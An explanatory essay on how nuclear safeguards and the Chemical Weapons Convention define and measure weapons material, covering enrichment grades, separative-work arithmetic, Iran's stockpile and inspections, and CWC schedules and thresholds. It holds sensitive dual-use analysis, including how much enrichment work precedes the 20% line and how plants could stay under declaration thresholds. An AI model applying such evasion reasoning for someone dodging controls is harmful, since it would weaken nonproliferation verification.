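Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235 but not uranium-238, so most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. Weapon designers prefer about 90%.

The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them using their small difference in mass. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, with each stage feeding the next. The depleted uranium left at the end is called tails.

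To go further, an operator can feed the enriched gas through the same centrifuges again or change the piping between them.

### The legal grades

Under Article XX of the 1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as published by the agency, uranium is "enriched" if its share of fissile isotopes exceeds the natural share. All enriched uranium is "special fissionable material", whether it contains 1% or 90% uranium-235, and the Statute sets no threshold at 20%. Natural and depleted uranium are "source material".

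States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of records, measurements and inspections. Their agreements are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. It covers all source and special fissionable material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, so safeguards apply to uranium at any enrichment level. Mining and ore processing are excluded, and the full procedures begin once the material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.

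Grade decides how closely inspectors look. INFCIRC/153 directs them to concentrate on material from which a state could "readily" make a weapon, without defining the word. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives the working values:

| Material | Class | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Indirect use | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
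| High-enriched uranium (20% or more) | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound |
| Plutonium (under 80% plutonium-238) | Direct use | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound |

Direct-use material is nuclear material that a state could make into an explosive without enriching it further or changing it into another element in a reactor. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a bomb, by the IAEA's estimate, after allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal bomb parts if it had already built the facilities and tested the process.

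These values change abruptly at 20% enrichment. One significant quantity is about 377 kg of uranium at 19.9%, but 125 kg at 20%. The Glossary states that it has no legal status, so these numbers guide inspectors but do not bind states.

Another IAEA measure, the effective kilogram, rises more smoothly with enrichment. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram is therefore 400 kg of uranium at 5%, 25 kg at 20% or about 1.2 kg at 90%. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT use it to decide which exports to report to the IAEA in advance. A sliding scale gives a state less reason to enrich to just below a threshold, though officials may find the scale harder to explain to a parliament.

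### Where the 20% line came from

The 20% line is usually traced to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States began supplying other countries with research reactors and fuel in the 1950s. American officials wanted to export fuel that recipients could not turn directly into a practical bomb, and early supply agreements, including one with Turkey in 1955, capped enrichment at 20%. The figure later spread into safeguards practice and national law. The US Code's *Definitions* (2004), for instance, reproduces a 1994 statute that defines highly enriched uranium as uranium enriched to 20% or more.

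The drafters chose 20% as a round number, and uranium's properties do not change abruptly there. The critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, grows steadily as the share of uranium-235 falls. At 20%, a bomb would need several hundred kilograms of uranium, making it impractical for most delivery methods. At a few per cent, no amount of the metal would explode.

The IAEA counts uranium enriched to 20% as direct-use material. Weapon designers prefer 90% because it allows a smaller weapon, though news reports often treat that level as a requirement for a bomb.

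The 20% line is a reasonable guide to whether uranium could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. It doesn't measure how much uranium a state has or what the state wants it for, and it is a poor guide to how much enrichment work remains before the uranium reaches 90%.

### How much of the work comes before the line

Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation starts from a value function, V, which measures how well sorted a mixture of two isotopes is. If x is the share of uranium-235, then

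V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture and rises toward either pure isotope. Separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed)

P, T and F are the weights of product, tails and feed in kilograms. Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 90% from natural uranium at 0.711%, and leaves tails at 0.3%. All the uranium-235 in the feed must end up in the product or the tails, which fixes the weight of the feed:

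F = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.2 kg

The tails therefore weigh 217.2 kg. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the total is

1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 ≈ 193 SWU

Now suppose the plant does this in two steps and stops at 5% on the way. For 1 kg at 90% it needs 20.8 kg at 5%. The later step's tails come out at the natural 0.711%, and the operator returns them to the start as feed. Mixing them with natural uranium wastes no work, because both have the same composition, and the two steps together still take 193 SWU. The same calculation for other stopping points gives:

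| Stopping point | Uranium needed at that grade | Work already done | Share of total | Work left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 30.2 kg | 140.5 SWU | 73% | 52.4 SWU |
| 5% | 20.8 kg | 149.9 SWU | 78% | 43.1 SWU |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177.4 SWU | 92% | 15.6 SWU |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188.8 SWU | 98% | 4.1 SWU |
| 90% | 1 kg | 192.9 SWU | 100% | 0 |

The first few percent of enrichment take so much work because they require removing so much uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment there are 19, and at 20% there are 4. A plant that has reached 5% has already removed most of the uranium-238 it will ever remove, and it has far less gas left to process.

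A limit based on enrichment level can therefore take effect only after most of the enrichment work is done. Anyone who sets a numerical limit, including a FLOP threshold for AI training, needs to know whether the number tracks the effort already made or the danger of the result. A late limit can still be reasonable. A legal boundary at 3% would track effort better, but it would put ordinary power-reactor fuel in the same class as bomb material, and governments would have had little reason to accept it. A treaty can keep the late limit and also restrict the size of the stockpile and the means of enriching it further.

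### The three limits in the Iran deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped enrichment at 3.67% and Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg for fifteen years. For ten years, it allowed Iran only 5,060 working centrifuges at the Natanz plant, all of them IR-1s, Iran's oldest model. Iran could keep about a thousand centrifuges at a second plant, Fordow, but could not enrich uranium there for fifteen years.

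The deal capped enrichment at 3.67%, far below the usual legal boundary of 20%. But that cap alone would have let Iran stockpile any amount of uranium at 3.67%, with 73% of the work of enriching it to 90% already done. One significant quantity of high-enriched uranium is 27.8 kg at 90%, and making it takes about 838 kg of uranium at 3.67%. The deal also limited the stockpile to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so Iran could hold roughly 203 kg of uranium, a quarter of the amount needed for one significant quantity.

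The centrifuge limit controlled how fast Iran could make up the difference. Producing a significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU, and starting with the full permitted stock would have reduced that by about 940 SWU. An IR-1 does at most about one SWU a year, so 5,060 machines would have needed at least ten months to do the remaining work. American officials said the aim was a year's warning, which is consistent with this estimate because the real machines did somewhat less than one SWU a year.

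Inspectors could check each limit separately by sampling the gas to find its enrichment level, weighing the stockpile and counting the centrifuges. If Iran had broken one limit while keeping to the other two, the violation would have taken time to become dangerous. The centrifuge limit was the only one based on capability, and it worked because the deal capped the number of centrifuges without trying to separate peaceful ones from military ones.

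### Iran's stock at 60%

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded all three limits. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. According to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*, no other country without nuclear weapons enriches uranium to that level.

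If the whole stock is enriched to 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. That fits IAEA director general Rafael Grossi's estimate of as many as ten bombs. He added that this does not mean Iran has a bomb, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* reports.

Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% would take about 114 SWU for one significant quantity. The 5,060 centrifuges that the deal allowed could do that in about eight days, ignoring the time needed to rearrange them. The limit on centrifuges gave most of a year's warning in 2015, but it would give hardly any with this stock of 60% uranium.

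It is unclear whether Iran can still do that work. The 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper. But Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025. The IAEA had planned to inspect it on the day the bombing started, and still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

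### What inspectors can see now

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost daily. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began, and at the end of June, after the fighting had ended, it decided to withdraw all inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026.

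The Iranian news site Tabnak has published a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026. In February, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The IAEA asked to inspect the material, and Iran refused. In September and October, inspectors did their usual work at the Bushehr power reactor, but they could not enter any of the other facilities they asked to visit.

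The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* says that the IAEA also can't locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. In the report, Grossi states that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This does not show that Iran has diverted any. All the figures describe the stock as of June 2025, and nobody outside Iran has been able to check them since.

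The IAEA's board can still act on that uncertainty. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, it may go to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency can't verify that no diversion has taken place. Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 15 May 1974 according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, contains the equivalent article, which the board invoked in June 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. New START offered no comparable next step when Russia announced that it "cannot confirm" the American bomber conversions.

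Iran's government argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board that blaming Iran would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings in the past 18 months, so the fear that inspections help an attacker has some basis. Grossi replies that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The text of INFCIRC/153 better supports his position, because it keeps the agreement in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT.

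The definition of enrichment is precise enough that neither side disputes what 60% means or how to measure it, but inspectors have no way to apply that definition.

In June 2026, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would have dealt with the stock, partly by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Dilution is simple, and it undoes separative work, so Iran would have needed months of centrifuge time to get back to 60%. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

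### How material leaves safeguards

Diluting uranium from 60% to reactor grade would change its class but would not end safeguards on it. INFCIRC/153 allows material out of the system only in defined cases, and the burden of proof varies between them:

| Case | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consumed, diluted or lost | Nobody can use the material in any relevant nuclear activity, or recovering it is impracticable | The IAEA |
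| Non-nuclear use | The material goes into something like an alloy or a ceramic | The state and the IAEA, by agreement |
| Exemption | For example, gram quantities in instruments, or plutonium with over 80% plutonium-238 | The state asks for it |
| Permitted military use | The material goes into a military activity other than weapons, such as submarine propulsion | The state chooses the activity, and the IAEA agrees only to timing and reporting |

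Most of these cases carry little risk. Exempted material returns to safeguards if its owner wants to store or process it with safeguarded material.

Paragraph 14, which covers military uses, is much wider. The NPT forbids nuclear explosives but not submarine reactors, which can use high-enriched uranium. A state that wants to use nuclear material this way must promise not to make weapons from it while it is outside safeguards, and must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. The IAEA may not ask for classified information about the military activity, and its agreement does not amount to approval of that activity.

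Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards stop "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". The document doesn't specify whether the activity begins when the fuel enters the submarine or earlier, when a military plant makes the fuel. With the earlier start, bomb-usable uranium would go uninspected for longer. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the IAEA about such arrangements.

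This exception depends on the material's purpose, while the rest of the system relies mostly on things that inspectors can measure. It was probably necessary for agreement, since states with naval plans would have resisted a wider ban. But it means the IAEA has to accept a promise about the material that most needs checking.

### "Manufacture" and "production"

Under Article II of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. The treaty never defines "manufacture", which could mean only assembling a bomb or could cover any step toward one, perhaps including enrichment.

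In 1968 William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate a middle reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on manufacturing nuclear weapons. He judged an activity by its purpose. He thought building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would producing components with no use except in a nuclear explosive. Enriching or stockpiling uranium for a peaceful programme would not count if it was under safeguards. This was the US government's interpretation, and other parties to the treaty did not have to share it.

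In Foster's view, enrichment to 60% doesn't by itself prove that Iran is manufacturing a weapon, but it is a reason to ask why Iran wants the material. Before the 2025 war, the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic Iranian weapons programme, though it and Western governments believe Iran had one until 2003.

INFCIRC/153 avoids most of this argument because its negotiators left the forbidden act vague and defined a measurable warning sign for inspectors to look for. The goal is timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so an inspector who finds 25 kg of uranium-235 missing doesn't have to prove what happened to it. The IAEA reports how much material is unaccounted for at each site, with a margin of error, and the state has to explain the gap.

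The proposed treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons has had less success. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed on a mandate in 1995 that used the word "production" without defining it. A draft that the United States presented in 2006 defined production as separating plutonium from spent fuel or enriching uranium to 20% or more. Other proposals would also cover lower enrichment levels, so that inspectors could monitor every enrichment plant from the start.

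The narrower version is cheaper to verify and exempts most of the power industry. The wider one gives earlier warning but subjects ordinary fuel plants to a weapons treaty, which some governments consider an unnecessary burden on their industry.

A second dispute is over existing stocks, which a ban on production, read literally, would leave untouched. Pakistan has objected that this would lock in India's larger stock, while most nuclear-armed states want to limit only future production. Two UN expert groups, reporting in 2015 and 2018, set out the options on both disputes without choosing between them. If the 20% definition prevailed, a state could still lawfully hold any amount of uranium enriched to 19%, which takes more than nine-tenths of the separative work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium.

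## Production, precursors and purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, defines a chemical weapon by its owner's purpose, and uses the type and amount of the chemical to test what the owner claims. It relies on purpose because no single number separates industrial chemicals from chemical weapons, whereas inspectors can grade uranium by its share of one isotope. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics and pesticides. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty.

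### Production, processing and consumption

The definitions are in Article II, which the OPCW publishes in full. Its last paragraph covers what a plant can do with a chemical:

- Production is the formation of a chemical through chemical reaction.
- Processing is a physical treatment, such as formulation (mixing into a product), extraction or purification, that doesn't convert the chemical into another one.
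- Consumption is the conversion of a chemical into another one through a chemical reaction.

A company that synthesises a solvent produces it, and one that mixes the solvent into ink processes it. A company that reacts the solvent to make a drug consumes the solvent and produces the drug.

These definitions depend on whether the molecule changes, not on the name of the process or the design of the equipment. An inspector can often check this by sampling what enters and leaves a reaction vessel. Uranium enrichment would count as processing under these definitions, because centrifuges separate molecules without changing them chemically.

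The definitions apply only "for the purposes of Article VI", which governs permitted industrial activity and its declarations. The ban in Article I is much broader and forbids states to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. A state therefore can't escape the ban by arguing that it only purified a nerve agent. The negotiators could keep the industrial terms narrow because the ban didn't depend on them.

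### Precursors

The Convention defines a precursor as any chemical reactant that takes part "at any stage" in the production of a toxic chemical, "by whatever method". Without the first phrase, a state could stockpile chemicals two or three reactions away from a nerve agent, and without the second it could switch to a production route the drafters hadn't thought of.

The definition is therefore very broad. Chlorine and common phosphorus compounds are precursors, and the chemical industry could not work without them. Only the word "reactant" narrows the definition, by excluding equipment such as reaction vessels and pumps.

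Article II also defines the "key component" of a binary weapon, which keeps two less dangerous chemicals apart until shortly before use. The key component is the precursor that does most to determine the toxicity of the final product and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals. A state that stores only the separate ingredients still has chemical weapons, even if the nerve agent forms only after someone fires the shell.

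### The general purpose criterion

A definition this broad needs an exception for ordinary industry to be workable. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only as long as their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. A 1992 negotiating draft held by the United Nations already has the same wording.

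The permitted purposes are:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Its origin and method of production don't matter. The definition doesn't cover harm to plants, so a herbicide qualifies only if it also harms people or animals.

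If a military laboratory holds five grams of a nerve agent and says it is testing gas masks, the purpose is protective and the amount is plausible. If it holds five tonnes and gives the same explanation, the quantity is inconsistent with that purpose, and the stock is a chemical weapon. Inspectors can measure the quantity even if they can't find out what the laboratory's director intends.

The type of chemical provides a separate check. A government's claim to be making a pesticide fails, whatever the quantity, if the compound is too unstable or too dangerous for farmers to handle.

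The definition covers toxic chemicals by default, so their owner must rely on an exception. In practice, the owner has to supply an explanation that fits the amounts. This is not a formal rebuttable presumption like START's rule for large bombers, because the convention doesn't say who has to prove what.

The criterion has mattered most for chemicals with large civilian markets. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, since it disinfects drinking water and is used to make many products. OPCW investigators didn't have to show that chlorine was listed, and they found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018. The Syrian government denied the attack.

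Chloropicrin, which farmers use to fumigate soil, is a more recent case. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025) reprints a *Kyiv Independent* report that Dutch military intelligence had confirmed Russian use of it in Ukraine. According to the report, drones dropped gas grenades that forced soldiers out of their dugouts and exposed them to further attack. Russia could not defend this by calling chloropicrin a riot control agent, like tear gas, because the convention's definition of that term excludes every chemical on its lists, including chloropicrin. Article I also forbids using riot control agents as a method of warfare.

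The exception for law enforcement was harder to apply. In 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre with an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, which killed more than a hundred hostages. Governments disagreed for years about whether the convention allowed police to use such drugs. In 2018, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board told governments that the technical discussion was exhausted, which left them with a legal and political choice. In 2021, the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, decided over Russia's opposition that law enforcement does not cover the aerosol use of drugs that act on the central nervous system. Governments can therefore also dispute what a list of permitted purposes covers, even when they agree on the chemistry.

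### What counts as a weapons factory

The convention requires states to declare their chemical weapons production facilities and to destroy or convert them. The definition covers equipment, and the building that houses it, that anyone designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 for the "final technological stage" of production. At that stage, the material flowing through the equipment would contain one of two things when the equipment is running:

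- a chemical on Schedule 1, the strictest of the convention's lists
- any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country or elsewhere under its control

The words "would contain" extend the definition to plants that have never operated, and the one-tonne test extends it to unlisted agents. A reactor that a state designed for a new nerve agent with no civilian market would therefore count as a weapons facility before it made any of the agent. A pesticide factory with a real market for its products would not count, even if its owner could adapt the equipment to make weapons. The definition also covers plants that fill munitions with agent.

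A second one-tonne figure exempts any facility whose capacity to synthesise the chemical is below one tonne a year. Capacity means the output shown in test runs under conditions set for maximum production, or the design capacity if there have been no test runs, so an owner can't qualify just by running a large plant slowly. Plants that make such a chemical as an unavoidable by-product are also exempt if it is no more than 3% of the total product and the plant is subject to declaration and inspection.

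The exemption excludes small laboratories, but mass is a crude measure of danger. A plant that could make 900 kg of nerve agent a year falls below the limit, although that amount could kill a very large number of people. The exemption only keeps the plant from counting as a production facility, so making even a small batch as a weapon would still violate Article I.

The rules for converting a weapons plant to civilian use are stricter than New START's rules for converting a bomber. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires the owner to destroy all specialised equipment and remove the building features that distinguish the plant from an ordinary one. The converted plant may not handle Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals. For ten years, inspectors can enter at any time, look at everything and take samples. Turning a converted plant back into a weapons factory is harder than restoring a B-52,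 because the owner has to rebuild the specialised parts while inspectors are free to visit.

### Why the schedules do not define chemical weapons

The Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must monitor. It states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

If the lists alone defined chemical weapons, a chemist could evade the treaty by changing one part of a listed molecule. The drafters made this harder by listing whole families of chemicals. The first entry in Schedule 1, for example, covers sarin, soman and every other molecule that fits a general formula. The general purpose criterion also covers agents known only within a secret programme, which no list could include.

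The guidelines for the schedules consider both danger and commercial use. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have little or no permitted use and either have a history as weapons or a high potential to become weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, and industry doesn't produce them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals may have large markets. Hydrogen cyanide is lethal and has been used as a weapon, but it is in Schedule 3 because industry depends on it.

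For precursors, the guidelines also consider how close the chemical is to the finished agent. A producer might use a Schedule 1 precursor in the final single technological stage. A Schedule 2 precursor may take part in one of the reactions at the final stage. A Schedule 3 precursor need only be important somewhere in production. Governments are meant to consider these factors, but a chemical doesn't have to meet all of them.

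### Thresholds for declaration and inspection

The Verification Annex sets out the duties that apply to the listed chemicals. Part VII, on Schedule 2, appears in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, and Part IX, on plants that make unlisted chemicals, appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The thresholds below apply to one plant or plant site over a year, except where the table gives another limit.

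| Chemicals | Activity | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin and ricin | Production at a state's single small-scale facility | Any amount | Always |
| Schedule 1, at another approved facility | Production of up to 10 kg | Any amount for protective purposes; over 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Always, if declared |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent in Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg |
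| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | Production, processing or consumption | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Production | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | Over 200 tonnes in total | Over 200 tonnes in total |
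| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | Over 30 tonnes of one chemical | Over 200 tonnes of one chemical |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes, and acquire no more than one tonne a year. In the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may be larger than 100 litres, and the combined volume of vessels over 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. An inspector can check these volume limits by measuring the vessels, even when the plant is idle.

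States must declare a Schedule 2 site once it exceeds one-tenth of the quantity that makes it subject to inspection, according to the UK government's guidance for British companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). This lets the OPCW know about sites approaching the inspection threshold without inspecting small ones. A site must be declared if it exceeded the declaration threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to do so in the next one, so a factory can't avoid declaration by pausing production for a year.

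The last two rows of the table cover plants that make no listed chemicals. The US Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Part 710*) defines a discrete organic chemical as almost any identifiable carbon compound other than oxides, sulphides and metal carbonates. States have to declare large producers because of their "versatile production capabilities", according to the UK government (2016). This part of the regime therefore depends on what equipment can do. Declared plants may face a short inspection, but they stay legal and their owners don't have to change anything.

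Inspectors also have weaker powers at plants that pose less risk. At a Schedule 2 site, they may stay for up to 96 hours, and the site must provide access to records as appropriate. At Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals, the limit is 24 hours, and inspectors see records only if the inspected state agrees that this will help. Schedule 2 sites get at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, while the other plants get at least 120 hours.

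### Thiodiglycol in an ink factory

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it is listed in Schedule 2 because it is also a precursor of mustard gas. An ink manufacturer that buys 14 tonnes a year and mixes it into its products is processing it, because the thiodiglycol doesn't change chemically. That quantity puts the site above both the declaration and inspection thresholds.

The site declares how much of the chemical it processes and for what purpose, including the type of product and whether it sells that product to industry, to traders or abroad. Inspectors can then check whether the quantities add up. If the delivery records show 14 tonnes, but the finished ink contains 13.1, stocks have risen by 0.2 and 0.1 has gone to waste, the remaining 0.6 tonnes needs an explanation.

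The gap might come from bad measurements, a leaking tank, theft, or someone diverting the chemical to make mustard gas. Before deciding which explanation is right, the inspectors can compare invoices with meter readings, look at the pipes leading from the storage tanks, and take samples to check for listed chemicals that the site hasn't declared. If they found traces of mustard gas in another part of the site, the owner's claim to be making ink would not excuse them.

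States must declare sites that produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, but not sites that only process or consume it. A plant that makes its own phosgene above that threshold must therefore be declared to the OPCW, while one that buys the same amount may not have to be.

An owner could also stay below the thresholds by dividing the work. Twelve factories that each process 0.9 tonnes of thiodiglycol handle 10.8 tonnes between them, but none has to declare its site. The purchases may still show up in trade data, because states report their imports and exports of scheduled chemicals each year, and the OPCW can compare the importer's figures with the exporter's. For years, the two often did not match because governments had no common meaning for "import" and "export". In 2008, according to the WTO, the Conference defined both terms "solely for the purposes of submitting declarations".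 An import is now the physical movement of a scheduled chemical into a state's territory from another state. States can keep their own definitions in customs law.

### Repairs without amendment

The negotiators left several gaps, including the meaning of "import". Amending Article II is very difficult because at least a third of the parties must support holding an amendment conference. A majority of all parties must then vote for the change, with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it. The Conference of the States Parties has instead issued decisions on what the existing words mean for declarations.

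Castor beans contain ricin, a Schedule 1 toxin, and mills crush them in bulk to extract oil for lubricants and cosmetics. A literal reading of the rules could have treated a single mill as holding many times the one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals allowed to its whole country. However, the mills don't isolate the ricin, and heating during processing destroys most of it. After taking scientific advice, the Conference decided in 2000 that mills need not report under the Schedule 1 rules.

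Many plants make a listed chemical in one reaction and consume it in the next without taking it out of the pipes, which is known as captive use. A company could argue that it never had a product to declare. In decisions of 2004 and 2005, the Conference settled on a test of capability, under which the chemical counts if it is stable enough to isolate, even if nobody isolates it in normal operation. The test is practical because a plant that already makes a precursor may need only an extra valve and a tank to collect it.

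The Verification Annex exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a scheduled chemical, unless the ease of recovering the chemical and its total weight together pose a risk. This standard is functional, but it gives companies no numerical limit. The Conference later set the limit at 30% for Schedule 3 chemicals, a figure that also appears in training material from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The same limit applies to Schedule 2 precursors. Agreement on limits for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 took until 2009. Mixtures containing these chemicals are exempt at concentrations of 1% or less, or up to 10% if the yearly amount stays below the inspection threshold.

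A fixed percentage is easy to apply but easy to exploit. A company with a 31% solution can dilute it to 29% by adding solvent equal to about 7% of the solution's weight. The company still has the same amount of the chemical but no longer has to declare it. Recovering the chemical may take some work, but the percentage no longer measures how much work is needed.

The Conference has had less success with the phrase "produced by synthesis" in Part IX, which covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Fermentation and other biological processes also form chemicals through reactions. If they count as synthesis, a large distillery might have to declare its ethanol. If they don't, a biotechnology plant could make large amounts of a complex compound without appearing on the OPCW's list of sites.

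OPCW's *Meaning of “Production by Synthesis” in Part IX of the Verification Annex* (1998) records that the Conference asked the Scientific Advisory Board to study how the term's meaning would affect declarations and inspections, but told it not to make recommendations or prejudge the decision. In OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018), the board recommended that "synthesis" cover any process designed to form a chemical substance. It also suggested considering whether to exempt some types of biological production plant or change the thresholds.

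The board's wider reading fits Article II better, because "production" there means formation through chemical reaction and "toxic chemical" applies regardless of the method of production. The practical objection is that governments would have to declare many harmless factories, and inspectors would spend time at distilleries that they could spend at more dangerous plants. For now, the board doesn't expect biological methods to be suitable for making traditional agents such as sarin, though it notes that they can produce toxins. The Conference does not appear to have adopted the board's reading.

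In 2025, the OPCW's Director-General asked the board to keep monitoring synthetic biology and industrial biotechnology (OPCW, 2025). A temporary working group on AI had begun its mandate that January. Neither the definitions nor the schedules seem to have changed later in 2025 or in 2026.

### Adding the Novichoks

The schedules are much easier to change than Article II. Any state can propose a change, and the Director-General has 60 days to assess it. The Executive Council, which has 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council favours the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. It takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties, so an uncontested change takes about a year. If a state objects, the proposal goes to the Conference, where a two-thirds majority can pass it if consensus fails,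 so one state can delay a change but can't block it alone.

Governments first used this procedure to change the schedules after the March 2018 attack in Salisbury, England. The attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility. Late in 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1. Russia made its own proposals (OPCW 2020). In November 2019, the Conference adopted additions from both sets of proposals by consensus, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

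The new entries are numbered 13 to 16 but follow number 8 in the annex, because Schedule 1 precursors already occupied numbers 9 to 12. Two cover families of Novichoks, one names a single further Novichok, and the last covers a group of carbamates, which are also highly toxic.

The Novichok used in Salisbury in 2018 was already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, even though no schedule listed it, because whoever brought it there had no permitted purpose for it. Adding such agents to Schedule 1 created new obligations for laboratories that hold them for permitted purposes. These laboratories must now observe the Schedule 1 limits and declare production above the small laboratory exemption. States must report transfers and may not transfer the agents to countries outside the convention.

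Listing a secret chemical agent creates a problem for verification, because publishing more about it could help others make it. OPCW (2023) reports that the Scientific Advisory Board found very little scientific literature on the new entries. Inspectors can't easily look for a chemical if nobody has publicly described its breakdown products. The Director-General agreed that these gaps were hampering inspection and verification, and urged governments to share what they knew.

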